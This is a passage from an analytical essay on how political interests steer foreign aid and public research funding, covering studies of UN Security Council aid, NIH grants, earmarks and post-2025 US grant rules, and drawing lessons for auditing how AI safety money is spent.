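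Even that wording may be too strong. Alesina and Dollar mainly compared countries with one another, and countries differ in ways no dataset records. Hoeffler and Outram therefore compared each recipient with itself over time. For the five largest donors, most of aid's links with trade and UN voting were then no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

They then used data from 22 donors to estimate how much each factor contributed to predicted aid. Fixed differences between donors accounted for about half. Of the rest, need accounted for 36%, self-interest for 16% and policy for only 2%. Population and the size of the donor's budget made up most of the remainder.

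I would not lean on those percentages, but the reasons should be stated without

 exaggerating them. The half that Hoeffler and Outram set aside partly reflects colonial and diplomatic ties, as they acknowledge, so some self-interest is probably hidden in it. They also count aid from other donors as a sign of need, although donors may simply be following one another. And because they measure each factor at its average value, the shares depend on where its scale has its zero. Democracy runs from −10 to 10, so a typical country scores near zero and democracy contributes little to predicted aid, however strongly donors reward it.

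In their simulation, interest plays a much bigger role. A typical country in Sub-Saharan Africa would get $2.81 per person from a donor. If its democracy score rose to the average for recipients elsewhere, it would get $2.94. If its trade with the donor rose roughly tenfold, to the average elsewhere, it would get $6.74.

The donors' stated purposes poorly predicted where their aid went. Germany's published goals at the time were to reduce poverty, protect the environment and build peace. They didn't mention German interests, whereas the United States listed its foreign policy interests as one of its two purposes. Yet Germany's aid responded significantly less to poverty than the average donor's.

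### A seat on the Security Council

If a comparison across countries shows that a donor's allies get more aid, the reason may be the alliance or something else about those countries, such as a port or a capable civil service. A better test would change a country's value to the donor without changing its needs, and the UN Security Council comes close to providing one.

Ten of the Security Council's fifteen seats rotate among countries serving two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, so a poor country on the Council has a vote that the United States may want for two years, and then it must leave. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared developing countries' aid during their terms with their aid at other times. They used American economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001, and allowed for worldwide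 changes in each year and for regional trends.

The coefficient for American aid was 0.466. Because the equation uses logarithms, a seat on the UN Security Council multiplies aid by e^0.466, or 1.59, an increase of 59%. The average country in the data received $26.45 million a year from the United States, in 1996 dollars. With a seat, it would receive about $42.1 million a year, which is $15.6 million more each year and about $31 million more over the two-year term. A country that normally received $2 million a year would receive about $3.2 million.

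UN aid rose by 8%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in these data. Even the 59% estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no increase to about 150%.

The evidence is stronger when the years are separated by how much the Council mattered, which Kuziemko and Werker measured by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned it. In the quietest third of years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, their American aid rose by nearly 170% and their UN aid by 53%. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead and can't foresee which crises will fall in their term, so whether they serve in a busy year is largely luck.

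The timing also fits.

| Year | Coefficient | American aid compared with the country's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Before election | −0.045 | −4% |
| Of election | 0.42 | +52% |
| First of term | 0.44 | +55% |
| Second of term | 0.715 | +104% |
| First after term | 0.202 | +22% |
| Second after term | 0.15 | +16% |

This pattern counts against two innocent explanations. If a seat merely drew attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid should have lasted, since the poverty did. If years of growing influence had brought the country both the seat and the aid, aid should have started rising before the election. The single-year estimates are rough, and the true effect in the two years after the term could be zero or well above zero. Pooling the years gives a firmer result, with aid about 73% above baseline from the election to the end of the term and about 5% above it in the three years on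 either side.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, partly because some records show no aid. Zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker entered it as $1, which makes a move from nothing to $1 million look like a millionfold increase. When they dropped those records, the gain in busy years fell from nearly 170% to about 40%, though it remained significant.

The result also doesn't show that interest drives most aid. Council members make up only about 6% of the records. If they were average recipients, a 59% increase for them would equal between 3% and 4% of all American aid. The design is poor at measuring how much of total aid interest explains, although it is good at detecting whether interest affects aid at all. Other donors may also behave differently. In a 2004 draft of the paper, Kuziemko and Werker found a similar pattern in German aid but no sign of one in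 French, British or Japanese aid.

### Objections and refinements

The design depends on election to the Council being unrelated to other things that affect aid. Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, raised a doubt about this while criticising Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's separate claim that the extra aid harms the countries that receive it. Bashir and Lim found that Council members did poorly even when their aid hadn't risen. They suggested that one possible reason is an unrecognised bias in how countries get elected. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) stood by their claim that members' leaders trade policy favours for "easy money".

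If such a bias exists, it weakens the simple comparison between members and non-members. It is less of a problem for the comparison between quiet and busy years, because it would distort that comparison only if it brought countries onto the Council just when a crisis was coming.

A seat on the UN Security Council also gives a country only the opportunity to be useful to a donor. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected the votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015 and divided temporary members by whether they had voted with the United States every time that year. American aid rose by about 42% for members that always had, with no clear increase for those that had disagreed even once. Averaging the two groups gives an increase of only 18%, which obscures the difference between them.

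This fits vote-buying better than a general sympathy for Council members. But relying on votes somewhat weakens the design, because countries choose how to vote but not when a crisis happens. A government that was already growing friendlier to Washington might have voted with it and received more aid anyway. Dreher and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for how often each country had voted with the United States in the General Assembly. The result held, though they acknowledge they can't rule out other hidden causes.

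A measure of interest also has to reflect the interests of the donors giving the aid. In *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, Kamanga (2025) studied 93 developing countries and found that those voting more often with the United States in the General Assembly later received more aid. Agreeing with the United States on votes the State Department had labelled important brought little extra aid. Kamanga measured aid from the rich donor countries as a group, and they have no particular reason to pay for Washington's priorities.

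### Does it help to give through an international body?

If one government's interests distort aid, an obvious remedy is to pool the money and let an international organisation distribute it. The smaller effect on UN aid partly supports this. Kuziemko and Werker point out that the US government can direct its own aid as it likes, whereas officials from many countries have to cooperate before the UN pays out.

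But the dilution depends on who runs the organisation. Of five UN agencies examined separately, only UNICEF, the children's fund, showed a clear effect: its aid to Council members rose 63% in busy years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been an American. The development programme, which Americans had also long led, showed a smaller rise that could be due to chance, and the other three agencies showed no pattern. Donors can earmark their contributions to UN agencies, so the United States may have been steering only its own money through UNICEF.

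Dreher and colleagues found no dilution of American influence at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States has the largest vote. Loans from each rose by about 51% for Council members that always voted with the United States, although for the World Bank the difference between these members and those that sometimes disagreed could be chance. They argue that a government may even prefer to act through an international body when it wants to hide a favour. Voters can easily see direct aid to an unfriendly country, and opponents can attack it, but few people can tell who was behind an IMF loan. Their results fit this argument, since American aid went to friendly Council members and the international loans went to less friendly ones.

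Bangladesh is one of the paper's examples. American aid to it fell in 1979, when it was on the Security Council and had begun to oppose the United States more often in the General Assembly. Meanwhile, IMF commitments to Bangladesh rose from nothing to $85 million, and then to $400 million the next year. The example fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a poor country can have many reasons to borrow.

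A shared fund for AI safety, perhaps run through the international network of institutes, would face the same problem. To judge its independence, you would need to know who appoints its director, who can earmark contributions and whether it publishes the reasons for its awards.

### Designs that would work for AI safety

Nobody can usefully run the aid regression on AI safety institutes. Kuziemko and Werker had 5,425 yearly records of American aid, but there are only about a dozen institutes, so adding or dropping one could reverse the result. Following each institute for three years would give about 36 records, but these would contain much less information than 36 separate cases because each year's budget largely repeats the last. Each government also funds its own institute, so no single donor chooses among them.

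Comparing the same funder's spending before and after an event is more promising. The event must have a known date and change what the government stands to gain without changing the danger to the public. A scheduled election or a turn at hosting a summit might work. A rival's new AI model usually won't, because it can increase both the danger and the government's strategic interest.

Suppose a government hosts an AI summit. The year before, its institute spends £4 million on tests that ministers can present there and £10 million on other safety research. Spending on the tests rises to £6 million in the summit year and falls to £4.3 million the year after, while spending on the other research rises to £11 million and then £11.5 million. If spending on the tests had grown at the same rate as spending on the other research, it would have been £4.4 million and then £4.6 million. The tests therefore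 got £1.6 million more than that in the summit year and £0.3 million less the year after. If the government had found a lasting need for the tests, it would probably have kept their funding up.

One case like this could still be a coincidence, for example if a large contract fell due that year, so the analyst should repeat the calculation for years with no summit. If the gap is often as large as £1.6 million, the summit probably does not explain this one. The date of the decision also matters. Kuziemko and Werker's American figures record when officials authorised or committed aid, while their UN figures record when it was paid, and the UN pattern ran later.

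Grants offer larger numbers, since one agency may consider hundreds of proposals. People who don't know which proposals won could score each for need, using an outside ranking such as O'Brien and colleagues', and for strategic interest, such as likely military use. Reviewers' scores would supply the quality. The aid equation then becomes:

chance of funding = a + b × need + c × quality + d × interest + error

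If d were 0.2 and the analyst scored interest as present or absent, a proposal with strategic value would be 20 percentage points more likely to be funded than an equally needed and equally good one without it. The equation has to include all three terms, for the same reason that an equation for aid has to include both need and interest.

The data also have to include rejected proposals. A list of funded proposals leaves out what the agency turned down, like a study of aid that excludes every country that got none. Where an agency keeps rejections confidential, the analyst can total its grants by topic, including topics that received nothing. Using O'Brien and colleagues' 105 areas would give 105 records for each year. The analyst could then check whether money moved towards the strategically useful areas after an election or a summit, and whether it later moved back.

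## How politics steers research money within a country

To tell whether an election moved research money, an analyst first has to know which way politics would push it. Political scientists disagree about whether to expect governments to reward loyal supporters or court swing voters.

### Loyal voters or undecided ones

In *Electoral Politics as a Redistributive Game* (1986), Cox and McCubbins predicted that risk-averse politicians would favour their core supporters, whom they know well enough to foresee how many votes a benefit will bring. In *Balanced-Budget Redistribution as the Outcome of Political Competition* (1987), Lindbeck and Weibull predicted that parties would court swing voters, because a small benefit can change the vote of someone with only a slight preference between the parties.

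Suppose a government has one AI safety laboratory to place, and two regions want it. In Northshire, the governing party's stronghold, the party is sure the laboratory would bring out 6,000 supporters who would otherwise stay at home. In Midshire, a marginal region, the laboratory would win the party either 14,000 votes or none, with equal odds, depending on what the opposition promises, for an average of 7,000. The party would choose Midshire if it wanted the most votes on average, but if it needed 5,000 more votes to stay in power, it would choose Northshire, because Midshire would leave it with an even chance of losing.

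Dixit and Londregan argued in *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics* (1996) that which group a party favors depends on how well it can deliver benefits to each. If the party has few contacts in Midshire and wastes a fifth of the benefit there, the average gain falls to 5,600 votes, and even a party that ignores risk will choose Northshire.

Neither choice depends on where the best researchers are. If they live in Southshire, which always votes for the opposition, both theories predict that Southshire will get less money. An analyst needs separate measures of how loyal a region is and how close its elections are. If money goes only to marginal regions, a regression on the governing party's vote share may show no relationship, because the party's own strongholds lose out along with the opposition's.

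These theories treat a party as a single decision-maker. But individual members of the US Congress have a good deal of power over spending, especially those on the appropriations committees, which draft the spending bills. Members need votes only in their own state or district. Most studies of politics in American research funding therefore examine whether institutions get more funding when a member of these committees represents them.

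### Earmarks and large projects

The most direct way for legislators to send research money to their home states or districts is an earmark, a line in a spending bill that gives money to a project at a named university. Earmarks bypass peer review, in which other scientists score competing proposals. Earmarked funding grew from under $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, almost a tenth of federal funding for university research, according to *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002).

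The paper estimates how much earmarked money universities get for what they spend on lobbyists. A 1995 law had made organisations disclose that spending, and the bills give each earmark in dollars, so de Figueiredo and Silverman could compare the two. Better universities might attract more money anyway, so the researchers controlled for departmental rankings. Universities might also lobby harder when they already expect an earmark, so the researchers used instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on differences in lobbying that some outside factor explains.

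Universities without a senator or House member on the appropriations committee got roughly nothing from lobbying. The average lobbying university with a senator on the committee got back $11 to $17 for each dollar it spent, and one with a House member got back $20 to $36. In the version published under the same title (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006), 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more in earmarks with a House member on the committee and 3.5% more with a senator. Even these small percentage increases can exceed the extra spending, because universities spend little on lobbying compared with what they can win. If a university with a House member on the committee spends $100,000 on lobbyists and receives $2 million in earmarks, another $10,000 of lobbying would bring in about $56,000.

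Scientific quality doesn't explain which universities won earmarks. Top research universities were less likely than lower-ranked ones to receive them, perhaps because they preferred to compete for grants. In *Do US Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?* (2002), Payne found that earmarked money may increase the number of papers a university publishes but lower their quality. Defenders of earmarks argue that peer review concentrates money in a few elite universities, whose scientists fill the review panels, and that it rewards safe projects over original ones.

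Politicians also find large technology projects hard to stop. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen and Noll examined six federal programmes to develop commercial technology, including a supersonic airliner, the space shuttle and the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, and judged four of them failures. Optimistic forecasts help a project get started, and by the time the forecasts prove wrong, contractors in many districts depend on the work and their representatives defend it. Six case studies are too few to show how large this effect usually is, but a national AI testing centre with sites in a dozen states would probably gain the same protection, even if its tests turned out to be useless.

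### Favouring home institutions under peer review

Peer review ought to make this kind of favouritism harder. According to *The History and Political Economy of NIH Peer Review* (Sampat, 2023), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. It has long relied on peer review. Traditionally, outside scientists score each proposal, an advisory council considers the scores and the project's relevance, and the director of one of the NIH's institutes makes the final decision.

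Hegde (2008), in *Political influence behind the veil of peer review*, tested whether members of Congress brought grants home anyway. The data cover NIH grants to 8,310 universities, companies and other institutions between 1984 and 2003. Hegde compared each institution with itself, using the number of members its state had on the House subcommittee that handles the NIH budget:

ln(grants) = institution's usual level + b × members + trend + error

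Each additional member from a state was associated with an estimated 5.9% more NIH money for that state's institutions, though the gains were uneven.

| Recipients | Extra NIH money per House subcommittee member | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All institutions | 5.9% | Yes |
| Small businesses | 10.3% | Yes |
| Public universities | 8.8% | Yes |
| Nonprofits, such as hospitals | 3.1% | No |
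| Private universities | 2.0% | No |

The effect disappeared when Hegde did not account for each institution's usual level of funding, apparently because states with members on the subcommittee had institutions that would otherwise have received less. Comparing each institution with itself revealed the effect, whereas the same kind of comparison in research on foreign aid removed much of the apparent self-interest.

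The timing resembles that of aid to UN Security Council members. Among institutions whose state had a subcommittee member at some point, funding was about 6% higher while the member served and then returned to its earlier level. Six of the nine departures were deaths or retirements from public life, so a decline in local research is unlikely to have caused both the departures and the loss of funding.

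Hegde attributes about $0.9 billion of the $20 billion in NIH grants in 2003 to House subcommittee members. That is about half the value of all federal earmarks for universities that year, even though the NIH system had almost no earmarks. The total assumes that a state's second member brings in as much as its first. Without that assumption, the estimated gain was almost zero for states with one member and about 11% for states with two, although neither estimate was precise enough to rule out 5.9% per member.

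Senators on the equivalent subcommittee made no measurable difference. New York's institutions received about 25% more funding while Senator Alfonse D'Amato sat on other appropriations subcommittees, but he is only one senator, so his influence is hard to separate from anything else that helped New York in those years.

### Choosing the topic before the reviewers meet

Members did this while almost never naming an institution to receive the money. In 20 years of reports on NIH spending, the House subcommittee never directed money to a named institution. The Senate subcommittee did so twice, for universities in Iowa and West Virginia, and both states had a senator on the subcommittee. But the two subcommittees constantly urged the NIH to study particular diseases or questions. In 16 of the 20 years, they also divided the money among the NIH's institutes differently from what its director had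 requested.

Moving money between research topics can change who receives it, even if reviewers honestly pick the best proposals on each topic. Suppose laboratories in one state usually win 10% of the money for kidney research and 2% of the money for skin research. If their representative persuades Congress to move $50 million from skin to kidneys, the state gains $5 million for kidney research and loses $1 million for skin research.

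The requests could also be very specific. For the 1996 budget, the House subcommittee urged research on the health effects of moderate drinking. The University of California at San Francisco received a grant on moderate drinking and heart disease that year. Nancy Pelosi of California was then a junior member of the subcommittee. Hegde points out the coincidence but doesn't claim that Pelosi caused the grant.

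So peer review seems to limit political choice among individual proposals, while politicians keep their influence over topics and totals. Hegde's results fit the second half of that claim better than the first, and they fit the kidney example poorly. The extra money went to fields in which an institution had previously won little, with gains of 3.6% in its weakest quarter of fields and 6.4% in the next. Its strongest fields showed no clear gain, though they should have gained most if members had simply enlarged the fields in which their home institutions excelled.

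Narrow requests could explain this. A university that does little heart research may still have one of the few laboratories working on moderate drinking, so a sentence requesting work on that subject would help it more than a general increase for heart research. NIH officials may instead have quietly favoured institutions in members' states. Hegde doubts this, because Congress kept giving the NIH more than the president had requested, so its officials had little need to win goodwill. But Congress may have been generous because of those favours. Hegde didn't match each request in the reports to the grants that followed, so the influence over topics remains a reasonable inference.

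Hegde and Sampat later studied such requests in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), which focuses on groups that lobby for research on rare diseases. They found that lobbying was associated with more congressional support for research on a disease. This shows that these groups also influence research topics, though they may care much more about patients than about which state gets the laboratory, if they care about the location at all.

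### Can politicians know what the public needs?

Reviewers can tell whether a study of kidney disease is sound, but they have no special authority to decide that kidney disease matters more than skin disease. Politicians also hear from people whom reviewers rarely meet. In the report on the 1984 budget, House members described testimony from parents of children with epidermolysis bullosa, a rare disease that makes the skin blister, and told the NIH to expand research on it. Legislators who pass on such information may help match funding to need.

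Hegde accepts that members may sometimes do this, but argues persuasively that it can't be the whole explanation, because a member who only wanted scientists to study a neglected disease would have no reason to prefer scientists from home. Hegde also treats the gains in weaker fields as evidence that members supported inferior projects. This is less convincing, because Hegde measured weakness by how little the institution had won before, so a newcomer with an excellent idea would also look weak.

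AI safety could easily produce similar cases. If criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital, the local representative may understand the danger before any expert panel has revised its rankings. That representative's request for research on such attacks may well reflect need. An analyst can check whether the next independent ranking also gives these attacks higher priority, and whether the money goes to the best teams or mostly to the representative's state. If the attacks rise in the ranking and most of the money goes to the state, the representative may have served both the public and the voters at home, and only the share that went to weaker local teams counts as a cost.

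### Reading a call for AI safety research

An analyst of AI safety grants should start with the call for proposals, because so much steering happens before review. A ministry might offer £20 million for "AI safety" but admit only research on attacks by hostile states, and require each team to include a domestic defence company. Even if the reviewers chose the best proposals they received, nobody could have won money to study misaligned behaviour, and no foreign team could have applied alone.

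An analyst using the grant equation from the study of aid would miss this steering, because every proposal here has strategic value and there are none without it to compare them with. The analyst can detect the steering only by comparing the call's topics with an outside ranking of needs or with earlier drafts of the call.

Eligibility rules need a reason that fits the work. A government can sensibly require security clearance from people who test whether a model can help build weapons, but it would be odd to require it from people who study how an openly available model represents numbers. A useful check is to list the strongest teams in a field and count how many the rules exclude.

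The choice of reviewers also matters, especially in a small field where the people qualified to judge a proposal often know the applicant or want the same money. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (Ding and Bu, 2024) cites a finding by Hoenen and Kolympiris that academics who had worked temporarily inside the US National Science Foundation (NSF) received about twice the research resources of their departmental colleagues over five years. Useful friendships could explain the difference, as could practice in writing applications or the NSF's habit of recruiting good researchers. A funder can reduce doubt about favoritism by publishing who appointed the panel and which members withdrew from which decisions.

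The last check is whether a minister or political appointee can overrule the panel and, if so, must explain why in public. This has become the main dispute over research grants in the United States.

### The American order on grants

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring senior appointees to review new federal funding announcements and individual grants. The appointees should not "routinely defer" to peer reviewers and can cancel grants that don't fit an agency's priorities, according to KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power*. Eight days after the order, the NIH's director told staff that such priorities could override reviewers' scores.

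The NIH also stopped using the cutoff score above which a proposal had a strong chance of funding, according to *Ginexi Written Testimony* (2026), submitted to the House oversight committee. Ginexi is a critic of the changes, but if the account is right, outsiders have lost a simple way to see when an appointee has overruled the reviewers.

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a binding regulation to put much of the order into effect. Mondaq's *A New Rulebook for Federal Grantmaking* (2026) explains that senior appointees would have to approve every discretionary grant (one that an agency chooses to award), and that peer review would be only advisory. Agencies could end a grant that no longer served their priorities. The rule would also extend restrictions on foreign collaborators, which could exclude some of the best teams in a field as international as AI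 safety.

One argument for giving elected governments more say is that voters can remove a president but not a review panel. According to The National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026), OMB's stated aims include accountability and transparency. The proposed rule also directs agencies to value rigorous, reproducible work above an institution's prestige, which addresses an old complaint about peer review.

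Each grant would have to demonstrably advance the president's policy priorities, and the appointee alone would decide whether it does. *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the rule, points out that an official could reject a grant to punish the applicant and cite policy as the reason. New priorities could also apply to old grants, so anyone checking AI safety money would be comparing it with a purpose that could change after the award.

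As of early December 2026, Congress has suspended the rule without repealing the order. A temporary spending law signed on 2 September bars OMB from implementing the rule, or anything substantially similar, before 11 December (Akin, *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*). The White House then considered a separate order that would let appointees block NIH grants, but backed away after Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected.

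Other agencies have continued with their own proposals. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that the NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules that mirror OMB's. The NSF's version would apply directly to its grants for trustworthy AI.

Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that senators from both parties have discussed extending the protections. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB has asked for another temporary spending law, lasting until 31 March. Whether the suspension also lasts until then depends on what Congress puts in that law.

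The courts have dealt mainly with cancelled grants. In July 2026 Judge Indira Talwani ruled that agencies can't end a grant because of goals or priorities they adopted after awarding it, according to E&E News' *Judge rules OMB can’t retroactively nix grants based on new rules* (2026). Feldesman's *Court Ruling Limits Agencies’ Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities* (2026) predicts an appeal. The judge was interpreting the existing grant regulations, so a new regulation might allow such terminations for later grants. The ruling also doesn't prevent an appointee from refusing to award a grant.

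If an agency publishes its reviewers' recommendations, outsiders can at least examine the rejections. Suppose reviewers recommend 40 AI safety proposals and an appointee rejects eight. If an independent panel rates those eight as highly as the other 32, and most of the eight come from universities in dispute with the president, merit is unlikely to explain the rejections. Politics may have an effect even when appointees reject few proposals, because researchers who expect a rejection may not apply, or may rewrite a project on misaligned behaviour as one on competition with China. To detect this, an analyst would have to compare applications from before and after August 2025, including those that no appointee saw.

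## What a national-security label has done to public spending

American researchers had reason to present their work as useful to national security long before August 2025. Defence agencies paid for nearly all basic physics research in the early Cold War, and Congress has twice since then made research funding conditional on a link to security. Framing a problem as a national-security issue means presenting it as a threat to the state, which changes who makes the decisions, who gets funded and what they can publish. It can also bring a field far more money than it would otherwise get, so an analyst has to find out what happened to related work without the label.

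### Physics after 1945

Historians have argued about what military money did to physics since 1987, when Paul Forman published *Behind Quantum Electronics*. It traced the growth of American physics by counting budgets, papers, conference talks and society members. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, explained the main figures in a lecture. Funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of that funding in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the NSF as a civilian alternative between those years.

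Forman argued that this money distorted physics by turning physicists from fundamental questions to techniques and devices that the military could use, while they still thought of themselves as free to choose. In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), Kevles agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he thought physics had flourished and diversified under them. Particle physics grew along with the branches of electronics that the armed forces wanted, and in his view physicists largely kept their intellectual independence.

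Both could be right, because a field can shrink as a share of the total while its funding grows. If fundamental work took 80% of a $1 million budget before the war and 40% of a $25 million budget after it, its share halved but its funding rose from $0.8 million to $10 million. The split is invented, but the 25-fold growth is Forman's figure. Counting can't settle the rest of the argument, because nobody knows what physicists would have studied if a civilian agency had multiplied their budget by 25.

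The 96% also depends on treating the Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency. The commission was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex, and it also paid for most of the country's big particle accelerators. Sorting money by agency would therefore make a search for new particles look like weapons work, and could do the same to a DARPA grant for research on misaligned behaviour.

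Later historians questioned whether device work and fundamental work were rivals. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the career of Marlan Scully, who worked in quantum optics, one of the fields that supporters of the distortion claim cite most often. Scully worked extensively on the foundations of physics as well as on applications, and each helped the other. He is only one physicist, and an unusually productive one, but his career shows that an analyst can't assume a military grant paid only for military research.

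In *Defending Cold War Science*, Wolfe accepts that the effects of military funding were "pervasive and pernicious" but thinks that historians who only follow the money miss why governments paid. American leaders wanted the world to see open science, supposedly free of government interference, as an advertisement for a free society. Paying for research that anyone could read therefore also served the state's interest. This makes openness weak evidence that a government is putting the purpose of the research ahead of its own interest, since it might publish its AI safety research generously for the diplomatic credit.

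The number of physics PhDs rose sharply again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Kaiser notes that the share of Americans aged 25 to 29 was falling at the time, so a growing supply of young people doesn't explain the rise. In the post-war decades, the number of physics PhDs grew about twice as fast as the number in other fields combined. It later fell more sharply than in any other field, while the share of Americans in that age group was rising.

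### When Congress demanded a military use

The Vietnam War made military research unpopular on many campuses. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield, who wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic research, persuaded Congress to limit what the Pentagon could fund. The Mansfield Amendment required every project to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", according to *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, gives the wording as "direct *or* apparent". That would have been a much easier test, since a project would only have needed to look relevant.

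Some programme managers expected to comply by rewriting project descriptions, and the National Research Council thinks this was often enough. But we know the Pentagon disqualified some projects, because GAO later looked into what had happened to their government-owned equipment. GAO also reported that the Air Force's own rules went further, requiring officials to check whether another agency would be better suited to each project and to record the answer in writing. Similar records would help an auditor of AI safety spending, but they are probably rare.

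The amendment didn't last long, but the National Research Council believes that it and the political mood behind it had a lasting effect on computing research. The ARPA (later DARPA) office that had funded much of the field's early work had classified all its computer research as basic. By the early 1970s, more than half of the office's budget was for "exploratory development", a category closer to practical use, and most of its growth after 1971 was in that category. Much of the basic research moved to the NSF, as Mansfield had wanted. One programme manager remembered "tremendous pressure" for work that at least looked likely to be useful soon.

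It's hard to say how much of this the amendment caused. The war was reducing the Pentagon's research budgets anyway, and the Nixon administration wanted more research directed at specific national problems. DARPA also hired a director from industry, George Heilmeier, in 1975, the year Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science reached its lowest point in two decades. By the time the pressure for applications increased, the computing office also had a decade of ideas to try out on a large scale and was already building the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

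Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* makes a stronger objection to the amendment, that research directed at an application is no longer basic research. DARPA's record doesn't fully support this. Robert Kahn, who joined in 1972, worked well under the new regime, and with Vinton Cerf he developed the protocols that still carry internet traffic. Yet Kahn evidently thought something had been lost, because when he took over the computing office in 1979 he made restoring the basic research budget a goal.

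Funding for computer science as a whole recovered strongly after 1976. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reports an estimate that funding from the four main federal sources rose from about $50 million to more than $500 million. The computer scientists who made the estimate were worried that so much of the money still came from the Pentagon.

In March 2013 Congress imposed a similar condition on political science, a much smaller field on which the NSF spent only around $10 million a year. An amendment by Senator Tom Coburn barred the NSF from funding political science projects unless its director certified that they promoted national security or American economic interests. The NSF cancelled its next round of political science grants, and Congress dropped the condition from the spending law of January 2014. The episode shows that a funder unsure how to apply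 a security test may stop funding the work, but it was too short to show whether researchers would have changed what they studied or only how they described it.

Both amendments required researchers to prove that they deserved money they had already been getting, and neither added money to make up for what they lost.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The government quickly increased spending on biodefence (research on protection against biological weapons). Most of the NIH's share went to its institute for infectious diseases, NIAID. The budget figures come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to critics of the increase.

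| Fiscal year | Biodefence, $ million | NIAID's other research, $ million | Biodefence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 2% |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 32% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 39% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 39% |

The 2003 figure leaves out $371 million for buildings. With that included, most of the growth came in a single year, and the budget then stayed near its new level.

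In March 2005, 758 microbiologists published an open letter to the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, in *Science*. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, the main organiser, had compared NIH grant records from before and after the change. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, the signatories said that funding for bacteria rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had risen fifteenfold since 2001, while grants for basic research on bacteria behind diseases such as tuberculosis and syphilis had fallen by 27% to 41%. The signatories had all held NIH grants in the relevant fields or helped to award them, so they knew the subject and had a stake in it. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that another 77 scientists, who worked at the NIH, soon made similar complaints.

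NIAID disputed the count in its reply. Ebright had counted grants from four review panels, but 21 panels handled NIAID's grants on bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 did in 2004. A drop in grants from the four could mean that applications had gone to other panels. He had also searched a database of project summaries, where the word "plague" appears in many grants that don't study plague.

NIAID also objected that the letter compared a five-year period with one of four years and four months. If scientists had won grants at a constant rate, the second period's shorter length alone would have produced a 13% drop. Adjusting for that reduces the declines from 27% and 41% to about 16% and 32%, which would still be large if the four panels were representative.

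NIAID's most persuasive evidence is that its budget for research outside biodefence grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, while the budget for the NIH's other research grew by 50%. If biodefence had taken money from NIAID's other work, funding for that work should have grown more slowly than funding for the rest of the NIH. NIAID added that the administration had already decided to give the money to some agency, whether the NIH, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, so refusing it would not have produced $1.5 billion for tuberculosis.

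Biodefence may still have crowded out other research less directly. Growth in all NIH research outside biodefence slowed from 9.7% in 2003 to 1.8% in 2005, and Congress might have given it more money if it hadn't just paid for biodefence. The comparison with the rest of the NIH wouldn't show a loss that both groups shared.

Spending can also rise while the number of grants falls. NIAID expected to support 3,280 research grants outside biodefence in 2005, down from 3,478 in 2003, although it was spending 9% more on them. The average grant cost about 16% more. NIAID blamed rising costs at a time when its budget had almost stopped growing. Over the same two years, its biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887.

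The number of scientists is limited, at least for a few years, so a team that takes up anthrax has less time for syphilis. NIAID addressed the question of whether researchers were leaving other fields by replying that they were still adding to knowledge about infectious disease and that fields change. That may be true, but its answer doesn't include how many left. The success rates NIAID published for 2004 were 25.9% for biodefence applications and 23.5% for others, so an applicant gained only a slightly better chance by switching.

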